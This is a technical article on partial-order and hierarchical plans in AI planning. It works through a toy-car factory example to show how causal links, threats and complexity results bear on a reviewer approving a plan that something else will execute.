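# Partial-order and least-commitment plans as specifications that tolerate variation

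## Plans that leave order and method open

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a plan. The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, but many plans are looser. A partial-order plan lists its steps but fixes the order of only some of them, and a hierarchical plan may name a task while leaving the method for later. Many different executions can therefore satisfy the same plan, and whoever carries it out chooses among them.

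Planning programs originally left order and method open to make their search for plans easier. This openness also matters when a person has to approve a plan that an AI system wrote and something else will run, because approving a partly open plan means approving every run it allows.

### Steps, preconditions and effects

Aiello and Georgievski's University of Stuttgart lecture notes, *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), start with the state, a description of how things stand at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. The goal is a set of conditions that should hold at the end. In their example, a person is at home behind a locked door, without the keys, and wants to be outside with them. Opening the door requires the keys and leaving requires an open door, so the plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave.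 Each action in the plan is a plan step, and a plan that fixes the order of all its steps is a total-order plan.

In this setting, which researchers call classical planning, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes except through the actions themselves.

### The toy-car factory

The person with the keys has only one sensible order to follow, but most jobs leave some of the order open. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 1998) describes a factory that assembles LEGO cars, a simplified version of a line on which students at Linköping University learned digital control. Fitting the wheels takes five steps.

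| Step | Duration (time units) | Must come after |
|---|---|---|
| Move wheels to station 2 | 1 | – |
| Pressurize the air container | 5 | – |
| Inflate tyres | 4 | moving the wheels; pressurizing |
| Move chassis to station 2 | 2 | – |
| Mount wheels on chassis | 4 | inflating; moving the chassis |

Bäckström begins with a total-order plan, listed from top to bottom in the table. Two of its ordering constraints are unnecessary, because the air container can be filled before the wheels arrive and the chassis can move before the tyres are full. Dropping both leaves the constraints in the right-hand column. Removing any one of these would allow a sequence that fails, such as one that tries to inflate the tyres from an empty container.

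What remains is a partial-order plan, formally a pair ⟨A, ≺⟩, where A is the set of steps and ≺ is a strict partial order on them. This means that no step comes before itself, and if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. Every requirement that one step precede another is an ordering constraint, whether the plan states it or it follows from other constraints. For example, the table does not list pressurizing before mounting, but the constraint holds because pressurizing comes before inflating and inflating comes before mounting.

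A linearization is one complete sequence of the steps that respects every ordering constraint. The wheel-fitting plan has eight. Mounting always comes last. Moving the wheels and pressurizing can happen in either order before inflating, and the chassis can arrive at any of four points before, between or after those three steps, which gives two times four sequences. Without constraints, the five steps would have 120 sequences. Bäckström counts a partial-order plan as valid only if every linearization is valid, so all eight must end with wheels on a chassis. Planners can keep causal links, which record that one step supplies a condition a later step needs, and use them to establish validity without trying each sequence.

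Leaving two steps unordered permits either sequence but doesn't by itself permit doing both at once, and Bäckström defines parallel execution separately. A partial-order plan may also allow only one order. In the textbook example in artint.info's *Partial-Order Planning*, a robot has to deliver coffee and pick up the mail. The partial-order planner produces a plan with exactly one linearization, because moving to one room takes the robot out of the room where another step must happen.

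### Tasks and methods

A plan can also leave open how to do something. In a hierarchical task network (HTN), as Aiello and Georgievski define it, some tasks are primitive, which means a single action accomplishes them, and others are abstract. Each abstract task has one or more methods, each of which is a smaller network of tasks with constraints on them. The planner starts from an initial network of tasks instead of a goal state. It picks an abstract task, replaces it with the tasks from one of its methods, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain.

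Bäckström's factory has one way to fill a tyre. If it also had a hand pump, inflating the tyres could be an abstract task with two methods, one that pressurizes the container and fills the tyres from it, and one that uses the pump. A plan that specifies only the abstract task permits either method but no others, so a worker who fills the tyres at a petrol station has not carried out the plan.

The quality of the plans depends heavily on whoever writes the methods. Aiello and Georgievski recount that SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, was disqualified from the International Planning Competition in 2000. The stated reason was that people had written its domain knowledge badly, so it produced plans that did not solve the problems.

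### Least commitment as a way to search

Researchers first left parts of a plan open to make the search for a plan easier. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, traces the idea to a three-block puzzle called the Sussman anomaly. Block C starts on block A, with block B beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only one block may move at a time. A planner that finishes one half of the goal before starting the other gets stuck either way. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck under both. If it clears A and puts A on B first, the planner can no longer move B. HACKER, Gerald Sussman's 1973 planner, got past this only with what Sussman called a hack.

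Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed avoiding "premature commitments to a particular order". Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, put the steps for both halves of the goal into the plan with no order between them, and ordered them only once a conflict appeared. This policy of deciding nothing about a plan until something forces the decision is called least commitment. It reduces backtracking, in which a program undoes a wrong guess and tries another, because the planner makes fewer guesses.

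The three moves that solve the puzzle work in only one order: C goes to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Least commitment was a way of searching for a plan, and the resulting plan could be as rigid as any other.

Chapman tried to copy NOAH for a different project. After four readings of Sacerdoti's work and three misconceived implementations, Chapman had a planner that worked, "but no idea why". Trying to find out led to TWEAK, a simplified planner with a proof that it finds a solution whenever one exists, and to a clear account of unfinished plans. In TWEAK, an incomplete plan represents all the complete plans that could result from adding constraints to it. Something is necessarily true of the incomplete plan if it is true of every completion, and possibly true if it is true of at least one. Planning is finished when every completion solves the problem. Anyone who approves a partly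 open plan needs the same distinction, because checking that one likely execution is acceptable shows only that the plan is possibly acceptable.

The planners SNLP (1991) and UCPOP (1992) developed the approach further, and by then most of the field assumed it was superior. *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* (Minton, Bresina and Drummond, 1994) tested that assumption by comparing two planners that differed essentially in one operation. The total-order planner ordered each new step relative to all the others, while the partial-order planner ordered it only relative to steps that interacted with it, for example by destroying a condition it needed. The paper proved that the partial-order planner's search tree is never larger than the total-order planner's and can be exponentially smaller.

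The partial-order planner's smaller search tree helped with one search method but not another. On 44 randomly generated block-stacking problems, it explored fewer plans under depth-first search, which follows one line of choices to its end before trying another. Under iterative sampling, which follows random paths until one succeeds, the two planners explored about the same number. Minton and colleagues attribute the difference to how solutions cluster in the tree. Depth-first search can spend a long time in a region without solutions, and these regions are larger in a larger tree, whereas random sampling is fairly insensitive to where the solutions lie. Preferring the ordering that left the fewest unmet preconditions also made more difference than partial ordering did. These results come from a single domain, though it was one that had helped make least commitment popular.

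Planners that search through states of the world then outperformed partial-order planners because they could quickly estimate the distance to the goal, and by the late 1990s researchers had largely given up partial-order planners for classical problems. Howsam, Oates and Bercher (2026), in *Reviving Partial Order Causal Link (POCL) Planning*, attribute the failure of later revivals to two obstacles. An estimate that respects the structure of a partial plan is NP-hard to compute, even if it ignores the conditions that future actions destroy, while a state-based planner can compute the corresponding estimate in polynomial time. Partial plans also grow quadratically with search depth, whereas a state description stays the same size. Partial-order planning is still used in plan optimization, hierarchical planning and temporal planning.

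### The argument from flexible execution

A second argument for partial-order plans is that, after the search, an executor with several permitted sequences can adapt when something goes wrong. If the chassis is late, the factory can work on the tyres, but it would have to wait under a fixed sequence that put the chassis first.

Minton and colleagues called this "at best, a weak justification" for partial-order planners, because one can find a total-order plan by whatever method is fastest and then remove the unnecessary orderings with negligible extra computation. That seems right about planners, but it doesn't weaken the case for partial-order plans, since nobody would remove the orderings unless the looser plan were worth having.

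Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011) argue in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* that producing a plan quickly is not enough if the world then departs from what the planner expected. Their system watches the state of the world during execution and switches between linearizations of the plan when it needs to. They found that a plan with few ordering constraints can remain usable in exponentially more states than a single sequence of actions. Nguyen and Kambhampati (2001) similarly report in *Reviving Partial Order Planning* that plans from their planner, RePOP, tended to be more flexible to execute than those from the 1995 planner Graphplan and from planners that search through states of the world.

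### Approving a plan that something else will run

The separation between the planner and whoever carries out the plan dates back to NOAH. Tate (1976) describes the project behind NOAH, the Computer Based Consultant, which was intended to guide an apprentice mechanical engineer through workbench jobs such as assembling an air compressor. The system handed tasks to the apprentice, who could signal whether they were feasible, and the planner could break a task into more detailed ones.

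Approving the plan is a further role, and it is central to the open agency model of Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler contrasts this model with the familiar picture of a single powerful agent that forms its plans internally, perhaps uninterpretably, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models propose a variety of plans in response to a prompt. Separate critics compare and evaluate the proposals and help select among them. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within budgets and schedules, and further monitoring guides revisions to the plan. Drexler has in mind projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many people.

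The model divides up roles but does not require a different system for each, so a single large model could in principle fill them all. The plan must, however, exist outside whatever produced it. Downstream components must be able to read it as actions, and Drexler expects, with caveats, that humans will be able to read it too. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

Drexler does not prescribe a format for these plans or say how much they should settle in advance. In this section, the reviewer approves a plan, and the executor carries it out and settles its open choices. A reviewer who approves the wheel-fitting plan has approved eight sequences. Suppose that a chassis waiting at station 2 blocks a fire door that nobody told the planner about. All eight sequences are still valid, and the executor is free to choose one that leaves the chassis there throughout the inflation.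 What can the reviewer know about every permitted run without inspecting each one, and which choices are safe to leave to the executor?

A plan can leave order, timing or method open. Order is the most familiar case, and the constraints in ≺ limit which orders are allowed. Timing is separate from order, because even a total-order plan can leave the starting times free. Bäckström distinguishes a plan, which gives the actions and their order, from a schedule, which assigns exact times and may have to meet deadlines. The factory's five steps take 16 time units when done one after another. If the factory overlaps what it can, they take 13, the length of the chain from pressurizing through inflating to mounting. Method is open wherever an abstract task remains, but the choice is limited to the methods written for that task.

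The fourth thing a plan can leave open is the choice of objects. The plan calls for a set of wheels from storage without specifying which set. Chapman represents this choice with variables, and with constraints that require two variables to stand for the same object or different ones. Every variable must have a definite value by the time its step runs. A reviewer may care much more about which wheels go on the car than about whether they reached the station before the air container was full. But flex, a common measure of a plan's freedom, is the share of step pairs left unordered, so it doesn't measure freedom in the choice of wheels.

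## When every permitted order works: causal links and threats

A reviewer could check the eight ways of fitting the wheels one at a time, but the number of linearizations grows very quickly as steps are added. Twenty steps with no constraints between them can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. A test based on causal links covers every permitted order at once.

### The causal-link test

The test treats the starting situation and the goal as two extra steps. The start step comes before all the others, and its effects are the initial facts. The finish step comes after all the others, and its preconditions are the goal. The same rules then apply to the initial facts, the goal and the steps in between.

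A causal link names a producer, a condition and a consumer, and requires the producer to come before the consumer. A precondition without a link is an open precondition. A threat is another step that destroys the condition and that the ordering constraints allow between the producer and the consumer. In *Optimal Partial-Order Plan Relaxation via MaxSAT*, Muise, Beck and McIlraith (2016) credit McAllester and Rosenblitt (1991) with the central theorem that every linearization of a plan reaches the goal if the plan has no open preconditions and no threats.

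In any linearization, when a step's turn comes, the producer of each condition it needs has already run, because the links put producers first. No step in between can have destroyed the condition, because such a step would be a threat. The step can therefore run, and the same reasoning applies to each later step, up to the finish step.

Bäckström leaves the preconditions and effects of the factory's steps to common sense. Spelled out, the conditions that hold the wheel-fitting plan together are these:

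| Condition | Producer | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels at station 2 | Moving the wheels | Inflating; mounting |
| Air container full | Pressurizing | Inflating |
| Tyres full | Inflating | Mounting |
| Chassis at station 2 | Moving the chassis | Mounting |
| Wheels on chassis | Mounting | Finish |

The start step supplies everything else, such as the wheels being in storage. Some steps destroy conditions. Inflating, for instance, uses up the compressed air, but no other step needs it. The plan has no open preconditions and no threats, so all eight linearizations work.

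If inflating no longer has to come before mounting, the wheels and the chassis must still reach station 2 before mounting, but pressurizing and inflating can come later. The plan then has sixteen linearizations, and the eight new ones all fail. In one of them, the factory moves the wheels, then the chassis, and then tries to mount wheels with flat tyres. The test detects the fault without listing any sequences. A link's producer must come before its consumer, and inflating is the only step that fills the tyres, so "tyres full" has become an open precondition of mounting.

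### Promotion and demotion

Threats appear once the factory builds a whole car. This takes four more steps: moving the top to station 1 (1 time unit), moving the chassis to station 1 (2), mounting the top on the chassis (7) and moving the finished car to storage (3). The single chassis now has to visit both stations.

Mounting the wheels requires the chassis at station 2, and moving the chassis to station 1 destroys that condition. If the plan left the move unordered, the executor could bring the chassis to station 2, take it away again and then have nothing to put the wheels on. There are two ways to remove the threat:

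- Promotion puts the threatening step after the consumer. The wheels go on before the chassis leaves for station 1.
- Demotion puts the threatening step before the producer. The chassis goes to station 1 first and reaches station 2 afterwards.

The names "promotion" and "demotion" can cause confusion because some papers swap them. Oates and Bercher, in *Makespan Investigations of Sequential, Parallel, PO, and POCL Plans*, follow the original usage, in which promotion moves the threatening step later, and list several papers that do the opposite.

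Either remedy gives a working car, but no partial-order plan can permit both. Leaving the two station visits unordered would also permit sequences that mix them, with the chassis at the wrong station when a part is ready. Ordering constraints can't express "wheels first or top first, but finish one before starting the other". A planner therefore has to pick one remedy. In the textbook algorithm on artint.info, only this choice and the choice of which step should supply each condition require search.

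### Three reasons for an ordering

Every ordering that the links and threats require is there for one of three reasons. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) define these reasons in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, using labels that Siddiqui and Haslum introduced in 2012. The examples below come from the version of the car plan that fits the wheels first.

| Reason | Example | What goes wrong in reverse |
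|---|---|---|
| Producer before consumer | Inflate the tyres, then mount the wheels | The tyres are flat when the wheels go on |
| Consumer before destroyer | Mount the wheels, then move the chassis to station 1 | The chassis has left station 2 when the wheels should go on |
| Destroyer before producer | Move the chassis to station 2, then to station 1 | The chassis is at station 2 when the top should go on |

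The causal link requires the producer to come before the consumer. Promotion places the destroyer after the consumer, and demotion places it before the producer.

These labels would help a reviewer more than a bare list of constraints. Each one names the condition involved, so someone who knows the factory can check whether the reason is real. If a constraint has no such reason and doesn't follow from others that do, the plan doesn't need it. However, a reason only explains why the executor can't swap two steps if the rest of the plan stays the same. For example, the need to mount the wheels before moving the chassis to station 1 doesn't prove that every car must get its wheels first.

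### Valid plans that fail the test

A plan that passes the causal-link test works in every permitted order, but a plan that fails it may too. Muise and colleagues state that passing the test and working in every permitted order are equivalent. Bercher and Olz (2020), in *POP ≡ POCL, Right?*, show that they are not and cite other papers that make the same mistake.

Their counterexample, which dates back to 1991, has four abstract steps. The same structure arises when two people share a tool store. One fetches the drill, leaving the store unlocked, and later returns the drill and locks up. The other does the same with the saw. The goal is to have both tools back and the store locked. The only constraints are that each person fetches a tool before returning it, which leaves six linearizations. All six succeed because whoever returns last locks the store.

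The causal-link test rejects this plan because it requires one particular step to be named as the producer of the locked door. If that step is the return of the drill, the other person might fetch the saw afterwards and leave the store unlocked. Choosing the return of the saw creates the same problem with the drill. A planner can pass the test by requiring the saw to go out before the drill comes back, but this rules out one of the six working orders. This error is safe for a reviewer, since the test never approves a bad plan, but it matters more to someone who wants the loosest valid plan.

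Chapman's modal truth criterion is an exact test. For plans without variables, it requires the following for every step *c* and every condition *p* that *c* needs:

- some step that produces *p* comes before *c*; and
- for every other step *d* that destroys *p*, either *c* ≺ *d*, or some step *w* produces *p* again, with *d* ≺ *w* ≺ *c*.

Chapman called *w* a white knight. In the tool store, the white knight for each fetching step is the return of the same tool, so the plan passes. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, report that several researchers tried to simplify the criterion by deleting the white-knight clause. A planner can do without the clause because it only has to find some plan that works, but someone checking an existing plan needs the clause to avoid rejecting valid plans.

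Chapman's account needed two repairs, one of them to the proof of his criterion. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, noticed that the proof assumed that the steps it referred to could run, which was part of what the criterion had to establish. They proved the criterion without that assumption.

The second problem was Chapman's mistaken belief that exchanging "necessarily" and "possibly" in the criterion would produce a correct test of whether a condition could hold after at least one order. Kambhampati and Nau refute this with an example of two blocks, A and B, on a table. One step puts A on B, the other moves A from B back to the table, and the plan doesn't order them. Under the exchanged criterion, A could end up on B, because the step that puts it there could come last. But the step that moves A off B can't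 run first, because A isn't on B yet, so the only order that works leaves A on the table.

### When the check is fast

Nebel and Bäckström proved that checking whether every permitted order works takes polynomial time if each step has a single fixed set of preconditions and effects. The work grows no faster than some fixed power of the plan's size, even though the number of linearizations can grow far faster. The method checks each precondition as if all the steps can run. If every precondition passes, that assumption is correct.

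Finding out whether any order works at all is harder. Nebel and Bäckström illustrate their definitions with a robot called Robby, who has two errands that start and end in a hall. One is to enter room A, make a phone call and return, and the other is to enter room B, recharge and return. The plan fixes the order within each errand but not between them, which gives twenty linearizations. Eighteen fail because Robby would have to enter one room from the other or phone from room B. The two that work complete one errand before starting the other.

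In this small case, the two good orders are easy to find. Nebel and Bäckström proved that, in general, deciding whether a plan has any order that can run is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

Kambhampati and Nau's analysis explains this seemingly backwards result. To show that every order works, one can check each precondition separately, because preconditions that each hold in every order also hold together in every order. Separate checks are not enough to show that some order works, because each precondition may hold in some order without all of them holding in the same one. A reviewer can therefore find out quickly that a plan is invalid, but no known method always shows quickly whether the executor could have made it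 work by choosing the order carefully.

Conditional effects remove this advantage. A step has conditional effects if what it does depends on the situation in which it runs. Recharging, for example, fills Robby's batteries if they are nearly empty and damages them if they are full. Nebel and Bäckström report that with such steps, checking that every order works is co-NP-complete. A single bad order proves a plan invalid and is easy to check once found, but nobody has a polynomial-time method that always finds a bad order or shows that none exists.

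Kambhampati and Nau attribute the difficulty partly to the fact that Chapman's conditional steps can run even when their conditions don't hold. The steps then do something else, so the checker has to follow the consequences of each alternative through the rest of the plan. With ordinary steps, the checker can stop at an unmet precondition because it makes the whole plan invalid.

They also proved that the check becomes co-NP-hard when a plan leaves the choice of objects open and only finitely many objects exist, even if no step has conditional effects. So a plan that doesn't specify which set of wheels to use can be harder to check than one that leaves only the order open.

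Nebel and Bäckström describe a stricter, polynomial-time test for plans with conditional steps. It approves a plan only if it can establish that each step will have the same effects in every permitted order. The test rejects some plans that would have worked, but this seems reasonable when the alternative is to approve runs that nobody has checked.

### Deordering and reordering

Many planners produce a fixed sequence, which someone then has to loosen. Bäckström defines two ways to do this, both of which keep the same steps and require the old and new plans to be valid. A deordering can only remove ordering constraints, while a reordering can change them in any way, including reversing them.

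Bäckström's car example starts from a nine-step sequence that moves the wheels, pressurizes the container, inflates the tyres, moves the chassis to station 2 and mounts the wheels. It then moves the top and the chassis to station 1, mounts the top and takes the car to storage. The sequence takes 29 time units when the steps run one at a time.

The best deordering takes 25 units. The factory can move the wheels, the top and the chassis to their first stations while the air container fills, which saves 4 units. The remaining steps form a chain, and each must wait for the one before: pressurizing (5), inflating (4), mounting the wheels (4), moving the chassis to station 1 (2), mounting the top (7) and moving the car to storage (3). Deordering can't break this chain because it can't replace "wheels first" with "top first".

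Reordering can shorten the plan. If the chassis goes to station 1 first, the factory can mount the top while it prepares the tyres at station 2, and both jobs finish at time 9. Mounting the wheels and moving the car to storage take another 7 units, which gives Bäckström's figure of 16. But this figure omits the 2 units that Bäckström lists for moving the chassis from station 1 to station 2. The chassis must make that move before the wheels can be mounted, so the plan takes 18 units, which is still 7 fewer than the best deordering.

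Deordering keeps the original sequence among the permitted ones and adds others. The reordered car plan forbids the original sequence, since the wheels can no longer go on first, so a reviewer who approved only that sequence has approved none of the new plan's linearizations. Bäckström makes a similar point about deadlines and other timing limits. Any timetable that worked for the old plan also works for a deordering of it, whereas a reordering can rule out some or all of those timetables. Bäckström therefore considers deordering safe, and thinks reordering can bring much larger gains but can also make things worse.

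The "loosest" deordering can mean a minimal one, where removing any further constraint would make the plan invalid, or a minimum one, where no other deordering has fewer constraints. A kitchen example, adapted from an abstract one by Bercher and Olz, shows the difference. A cook needs flour, eggs and milk. A van can bring all three after someone loads it, and three helpers can also bring one ingredient each. The plan includes all of these steps and makes the cook wait for everyone.

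If the cook relies on the van, three constraints remain: loading before delivery, delivery before cooking and, by implication, loading before cooking. If the cook relies on the helpers, four remain, because each helper must arrive before cooking starts and the van must still be loaded before it delivers. Neither version can lose another constraint, so both are minimal, but only the van version, which has fewer, is minimum. If every step takes one time unit, however, the helper version finishes in two units instead of three.

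A minimal deordering is easy to compute by removing constraints one at a time, checking that the plan stays valid, until no more can be removed. This takes polynomial time whenever the validity check does. But Bäckström proved that finding a minimum deordering or a minimum reordering is NP-complete in the same setting. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the minimum, unless every problem in NP can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time.

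Bercher and Olz proved that finding the fastest deordering is also NP-complete, even when all steps take equally long. They traced the difficulty to choosing which step supplies each condition. If the causal links are fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A reviewer could therefore approve the links along with the plan and let a program remove ordering constraints without changing the links. The cook would then keep relying on the van, even if using the helpers would be quicker.

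### Either order, but not both at once

The times for the car plan assume that some steps overlap. The validity test doesn't show that they can, because it covers only sequences in which each step finishes before the next begins. In the tool store, the executor can return the drill before or after fetching the saw, but can't lock and unlock the door at the same time.

Bäckström adds this information with a second relation, written #. A parallel plan is a triple ⟨A, ≺, #⟩, and *a* # *b* means that *a* and *b* must not overlap at all, though either can go first. This is a non-concurrency constraint. Bäckström gives a basic rule for when two steps need one:

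- one produces a condition that the other needs;
- one produces a condition that the other destroys; or
- one needs a condition that the other destroys.

Returning the drill leaves the door locked and fetching the saw leaves it unlocked, so the two steps must not run at the same time (a # constraint), but they don't need an ordering constraint.

To see how the two relations combine, suppose that A must come before B, that B and C must not overlap, and that each step takes one time unit. The executor can run the steps in the order A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, or it can run A and C together and then B. If B and C could overlap, it could also run A first and then B and C together.

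Finding the shortest run of a plan with non-concurrency constraints is NP-hard in general, because the problem includes minimum graph colouring as a special case. It takes polynomial time if the plan already fixes the order of every pair of steps that must not overlap, but then the executor can't choose that order. The constraints also can't express some requirements a factory might have, such as running at most three steps from a group at a time or making two steps happen together.

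Researchers disagree about whether unordered steps can run at the same time when a plan has no constraint against it. Oates and Bercher describe a plan with two unordered steps, one that makes a condition true and one that makes it false, and a goal that doesn't depend on that condition. Under the usual definition for partial-order plans, the steps can run together, so the plan takes one time unit. Under the rules of planners such as Graphplan, they can't share a time slot, so it takes two. A reviewer who receives only a list of ordering constraints therefore needs to ask whether unordered steps can run at the same time.

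### Missing preconditions and effects

These results all depend on the listed preconditions and effects being correct. Nebel and Bäckström note that the classical setting also assumes the planner has complete knowledge. The test misses the blocked fire door because no step lists it as an effect and no step or goal requires the door to be clear.

Loosening a plan can make such an omission more dangerous. Suppose the air container leaks and stays full enough for only one time unit. Bäckström's original sequence for fitting the wheels still works, because inflating comes immediately after pressurizing. A factory could run it every day without anyone noticing the leak. The deordered plan passes the test, since no step in the model empties the container before the tyres are full. But if the factory does one step at a time, three of the plan's eight linearizations move the chassis between pressurizing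 and inflating. By the time the chassis arrives, too little air is left to fill the tyres.

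## Choosing the method later: what a hierarchical plan permits

A plan that leaves only the order open still lists every step the executor will take. A hierarchical plan may leave some steps unspecified, because an abstract task stands for whatever steps its methods produce.

Suppose the toy-car factory also stocks sets of wheels whose tyres are already full. The plan could then replace three of its five steps with one abstract task, "have inflated wheels at station 2", which has two methods:

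- On-site inflation consists of the original steps of moving the wheels, pressurizing the container and inflating the tyres, with inflating last.
- Fetching brings a ready-inflated set from storage in a single step.

The chassis still has to reach station 2, and mounting the wheels still comes last. Inflating on site gives the eight sequences of the original plan. Fetching gives two more, because the chassis can move before or after the wheels arrive. The plan therefore permits ten sequences.

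### How decomposition works

*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) defines an HTN problem as sets of facts, abstract tasks, primitive tasks with preconditions and effects, and methods, together with an initial task and an initial state. The tasks in a plan form a task network ⟨T, ≺, α⟩, where T is a set of identifiers, ≺ is a strict partial order on them, and α maps each identifier to a task name. The identifiers distinguish occurrences of the same task, such as inflating the tyres of two different cars.

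A method is a pair (*c*, *tn*), where *c* is an abstract task and *tn* is a task network that can replace it. To apply the method, the planner removes one occurrence of *c* and inserts a fresh copy of *tn*. The tasks in the copy keep their order relative to each other, and each inherits *c*'s ordering constraints with the rest of the plan. The unrefined plan permits a sequence of steps if some series of decompositions produces a network of primitive tasks, the sequence is a linearization of that network, and the steps can run in that order from the initial state.

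The executor can do other steps partway through an abstract task if the plan's ordering allows it. The factory's plan doesn't order the wheel task and the chassis move, so the chassis can arrive between pressurizing and inflating. A reviewer who assumed the wheel task had to run without interruption would count only six permitted sequences and miss the four in which the chassis moves partway through it.

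Methods can express some choices that ordering constraints can't. For example, a hierarchical plan for the whole car can give one abstract task two methods, "wheels first" and "top first", which allows either order but no mixture of the two.

Methods can also be recursive. *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021) describes a truck that has to get to location C. It can drive there directly from A or B, or it can first carry out the task of getting to A or B and then drive on. That task has similar methods, so the truck may go back and forth any number of times before it reaches C. Someone who approves "get to C" has therefore approved infinitely many routes, most of which include pointless detours.

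Much of the plan's content is therefore in the methods. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, recount that after SHOP was disqualified from the 2000 planning competition, people disputed whether giving a planner such detailed knowledge was cheating. The detail is useful to a reviewer because it limits what the executor may do.

### Checking a finished run

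After a run, a reviewer may want to check whether the executor followed the plan. This is easy for the toy car, because a log that includes fetching can only have come from the second method, and the reviewer can then compare the order of the steps with the constraints. But Behnke and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, even when the steps have no preconditions or effects, the plan has no ordering constraints or recursion, and two rounds of decomposition are enough to reach the steps.

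The difficulty lies in working out which task each step belonged to. Their proof turns vertex cover, a well-known NP-complete puzzle about graphs, into a plan and a log. Their illustration uses a graph with five points and six connections, which could represent a museum in which six corridors link five junctions. The museum wants to know whether guards at three junctions could watch every corridor. Each junction has a bell, and the plan contains these tasks in any order:

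- six corridor tasks, each of which rings one bell at either end of its corridor;
- two "no guard" tasks, each of which picks a junction and rings its bell six times; and
- twelve filler tasks, each of which rings any one bell.

The log contains thirty rings, six at each junction. The two "no guard" tasks must account for all the rings at two junctions, so every corridor task must have rung a bell at one of the other three. The log fits the plan exactly when three guards are enough. A polynomial-time method for checking logs would therefore solve vertex cover in polynomial time.

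Matching a log to the plan can still be hard even if we know which methods the executor chose. Lin and Bercher (2023), in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, proved that matching a log to a partial-order network of primitive tasks is NP-complete when several steps share a name, even when each step has to wait for at most one other.

Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, found that the problem is just as hard when the network consists of separate chains and there are only two kinds of action. For example, several workers might each have a fixed list of "lift" and "lower" instructions, with a single log that doesn't record who did what. The first "lift" in the log could belong to any worker whose list starts with "lift", and a wrong guess may not show until much later.

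The executor can make the check easy by recording which method it used for each abstract task and which task each step served. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the methods exist, that the steps match them and that the order of the steps respects the constraints. The reviewer needs an accurate list of steps but doesn't have to trust the executor's explanation of them, because a run fits the plan if any valid explanation of it exists.

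Restricting the order also helps. Checking a log takes polynomial time if the initial network and all the methods are totally ordered. Behnke and colleagues show that the methods then work like the rules of a context-free grammar, such as a rule that expands "sentence" into "noun phrase, verb phrase", and the log is the sentence to parse.

Brand and colleagues also found fast methods for networks of primitive tasks that are neither totally ordered nor completely unordered. They set aside any step that is unordered relative to all the others, then take the largest group of remaining steps with no ordering constraints between them. Checking takes polynomial time if the size of this group has a fixed limit. In the original wheel-fitting plan, the three steps in this group are moving the wheels, pressurizing and moving the chassis.

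### Finding out whether any run exists

A reviewer may approve a plan with abstract tasks before anyone knows whether its methods can produce a successful run. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in 1996 that this question is undecidable for plans that combine unrestricted recursion with partial order, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every such case.

The reason again involves grammars. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether the two have a string in common, and two unordered tasks can encode this question. Each task spells out a string from its own grammar, one step per letter, and recursion allows strings of any length. The steps' preconditions and effects can force the tasks to take turns, with the second repeating each letter the first has just written, so the run can finish only if the grammars share a string.

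The argument needs both recursion and partial order. Without recursion, the strings would be limited in length and a program could try them all. Under total order, the first task would finish before the second began, and a fixed set of facts couldn't store a string of unlimited length for comparison. Brand and colleagues use the same turn-taking technique on chains of primitive steps, where the question is decidable. They show that deciding whether any order works is NP-complete even with five kinds of action and four reachable states.

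A finished run is easier to check because its length limits how many decompositions the checker has to consider, while an unfinished run has no such limit. Behnke and colleagues proved that whether the executor can still complete an unfinished run in line with the plan is only semi-decidable. A search will eventually find a completion if one exists, but it may continue forever if none does. Someone monitoring a recursive, partially ordered plan therefore can't always tell partway through whether the executor has already departed from it.

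These are the main results for different restrictions on the hierarchy:

| Initial network and methods | Does any run exist? | Does a finished run fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial order, unrestricted recursion | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Partial order, at most one abstract task in each network, always last | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Total order, unrestricted recursion | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial time |
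| Total order, no recursion | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a program can solve with polynomial memory. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take more than polynomial time. So most of these restrictions make the existence question decidable but not easy.

Another remedy is to let the executor insert primitive tasks that don't come from any method. Behnke and colleagues report that this makes the existence question decidable, although checking a finished run remains NP-complete. It would also make the approval much less restrictive, because the executor could add any action in the model wherever the ordering allows.

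### What an abstract task guarantees

The factory's plan has no recursion and only ten sequences, so a reviewer could inspect them all. But a plan with twenty abstract tasks, each with two methods, has more than a million combinations of methods, even without counting the possible orders. It would help to know what each task will do regardless of which method the executor chooses.

Primitive tasks list their preconditions and effects, but in the most common version of HTN planning abstract tasks don't. Olz, Biundo and Bercher worked out how to infer them from the methods. They look at every way of carrying out a task that can run to completion. Let *R*ₛ(*c*) be the set of states in which task *c* can end if it starts in state *s*. A fact is guaranteed to hold afterwards if it is true in every state in *R*ₛ(*c*), and it possibly holds if it is true in at least one. A mandatory precondition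 is a fact that is true in every state from which the task can be completed. Applied to the wheel task, these definitions give the following:

| Kind of condition | "Have inflated wheels at station 2" |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed effects | Wheels at station 2; tyres full |
| Possible effects | Compressed air used up; ready-inflated set gone from storage |
| Mandatory preconditions | None |

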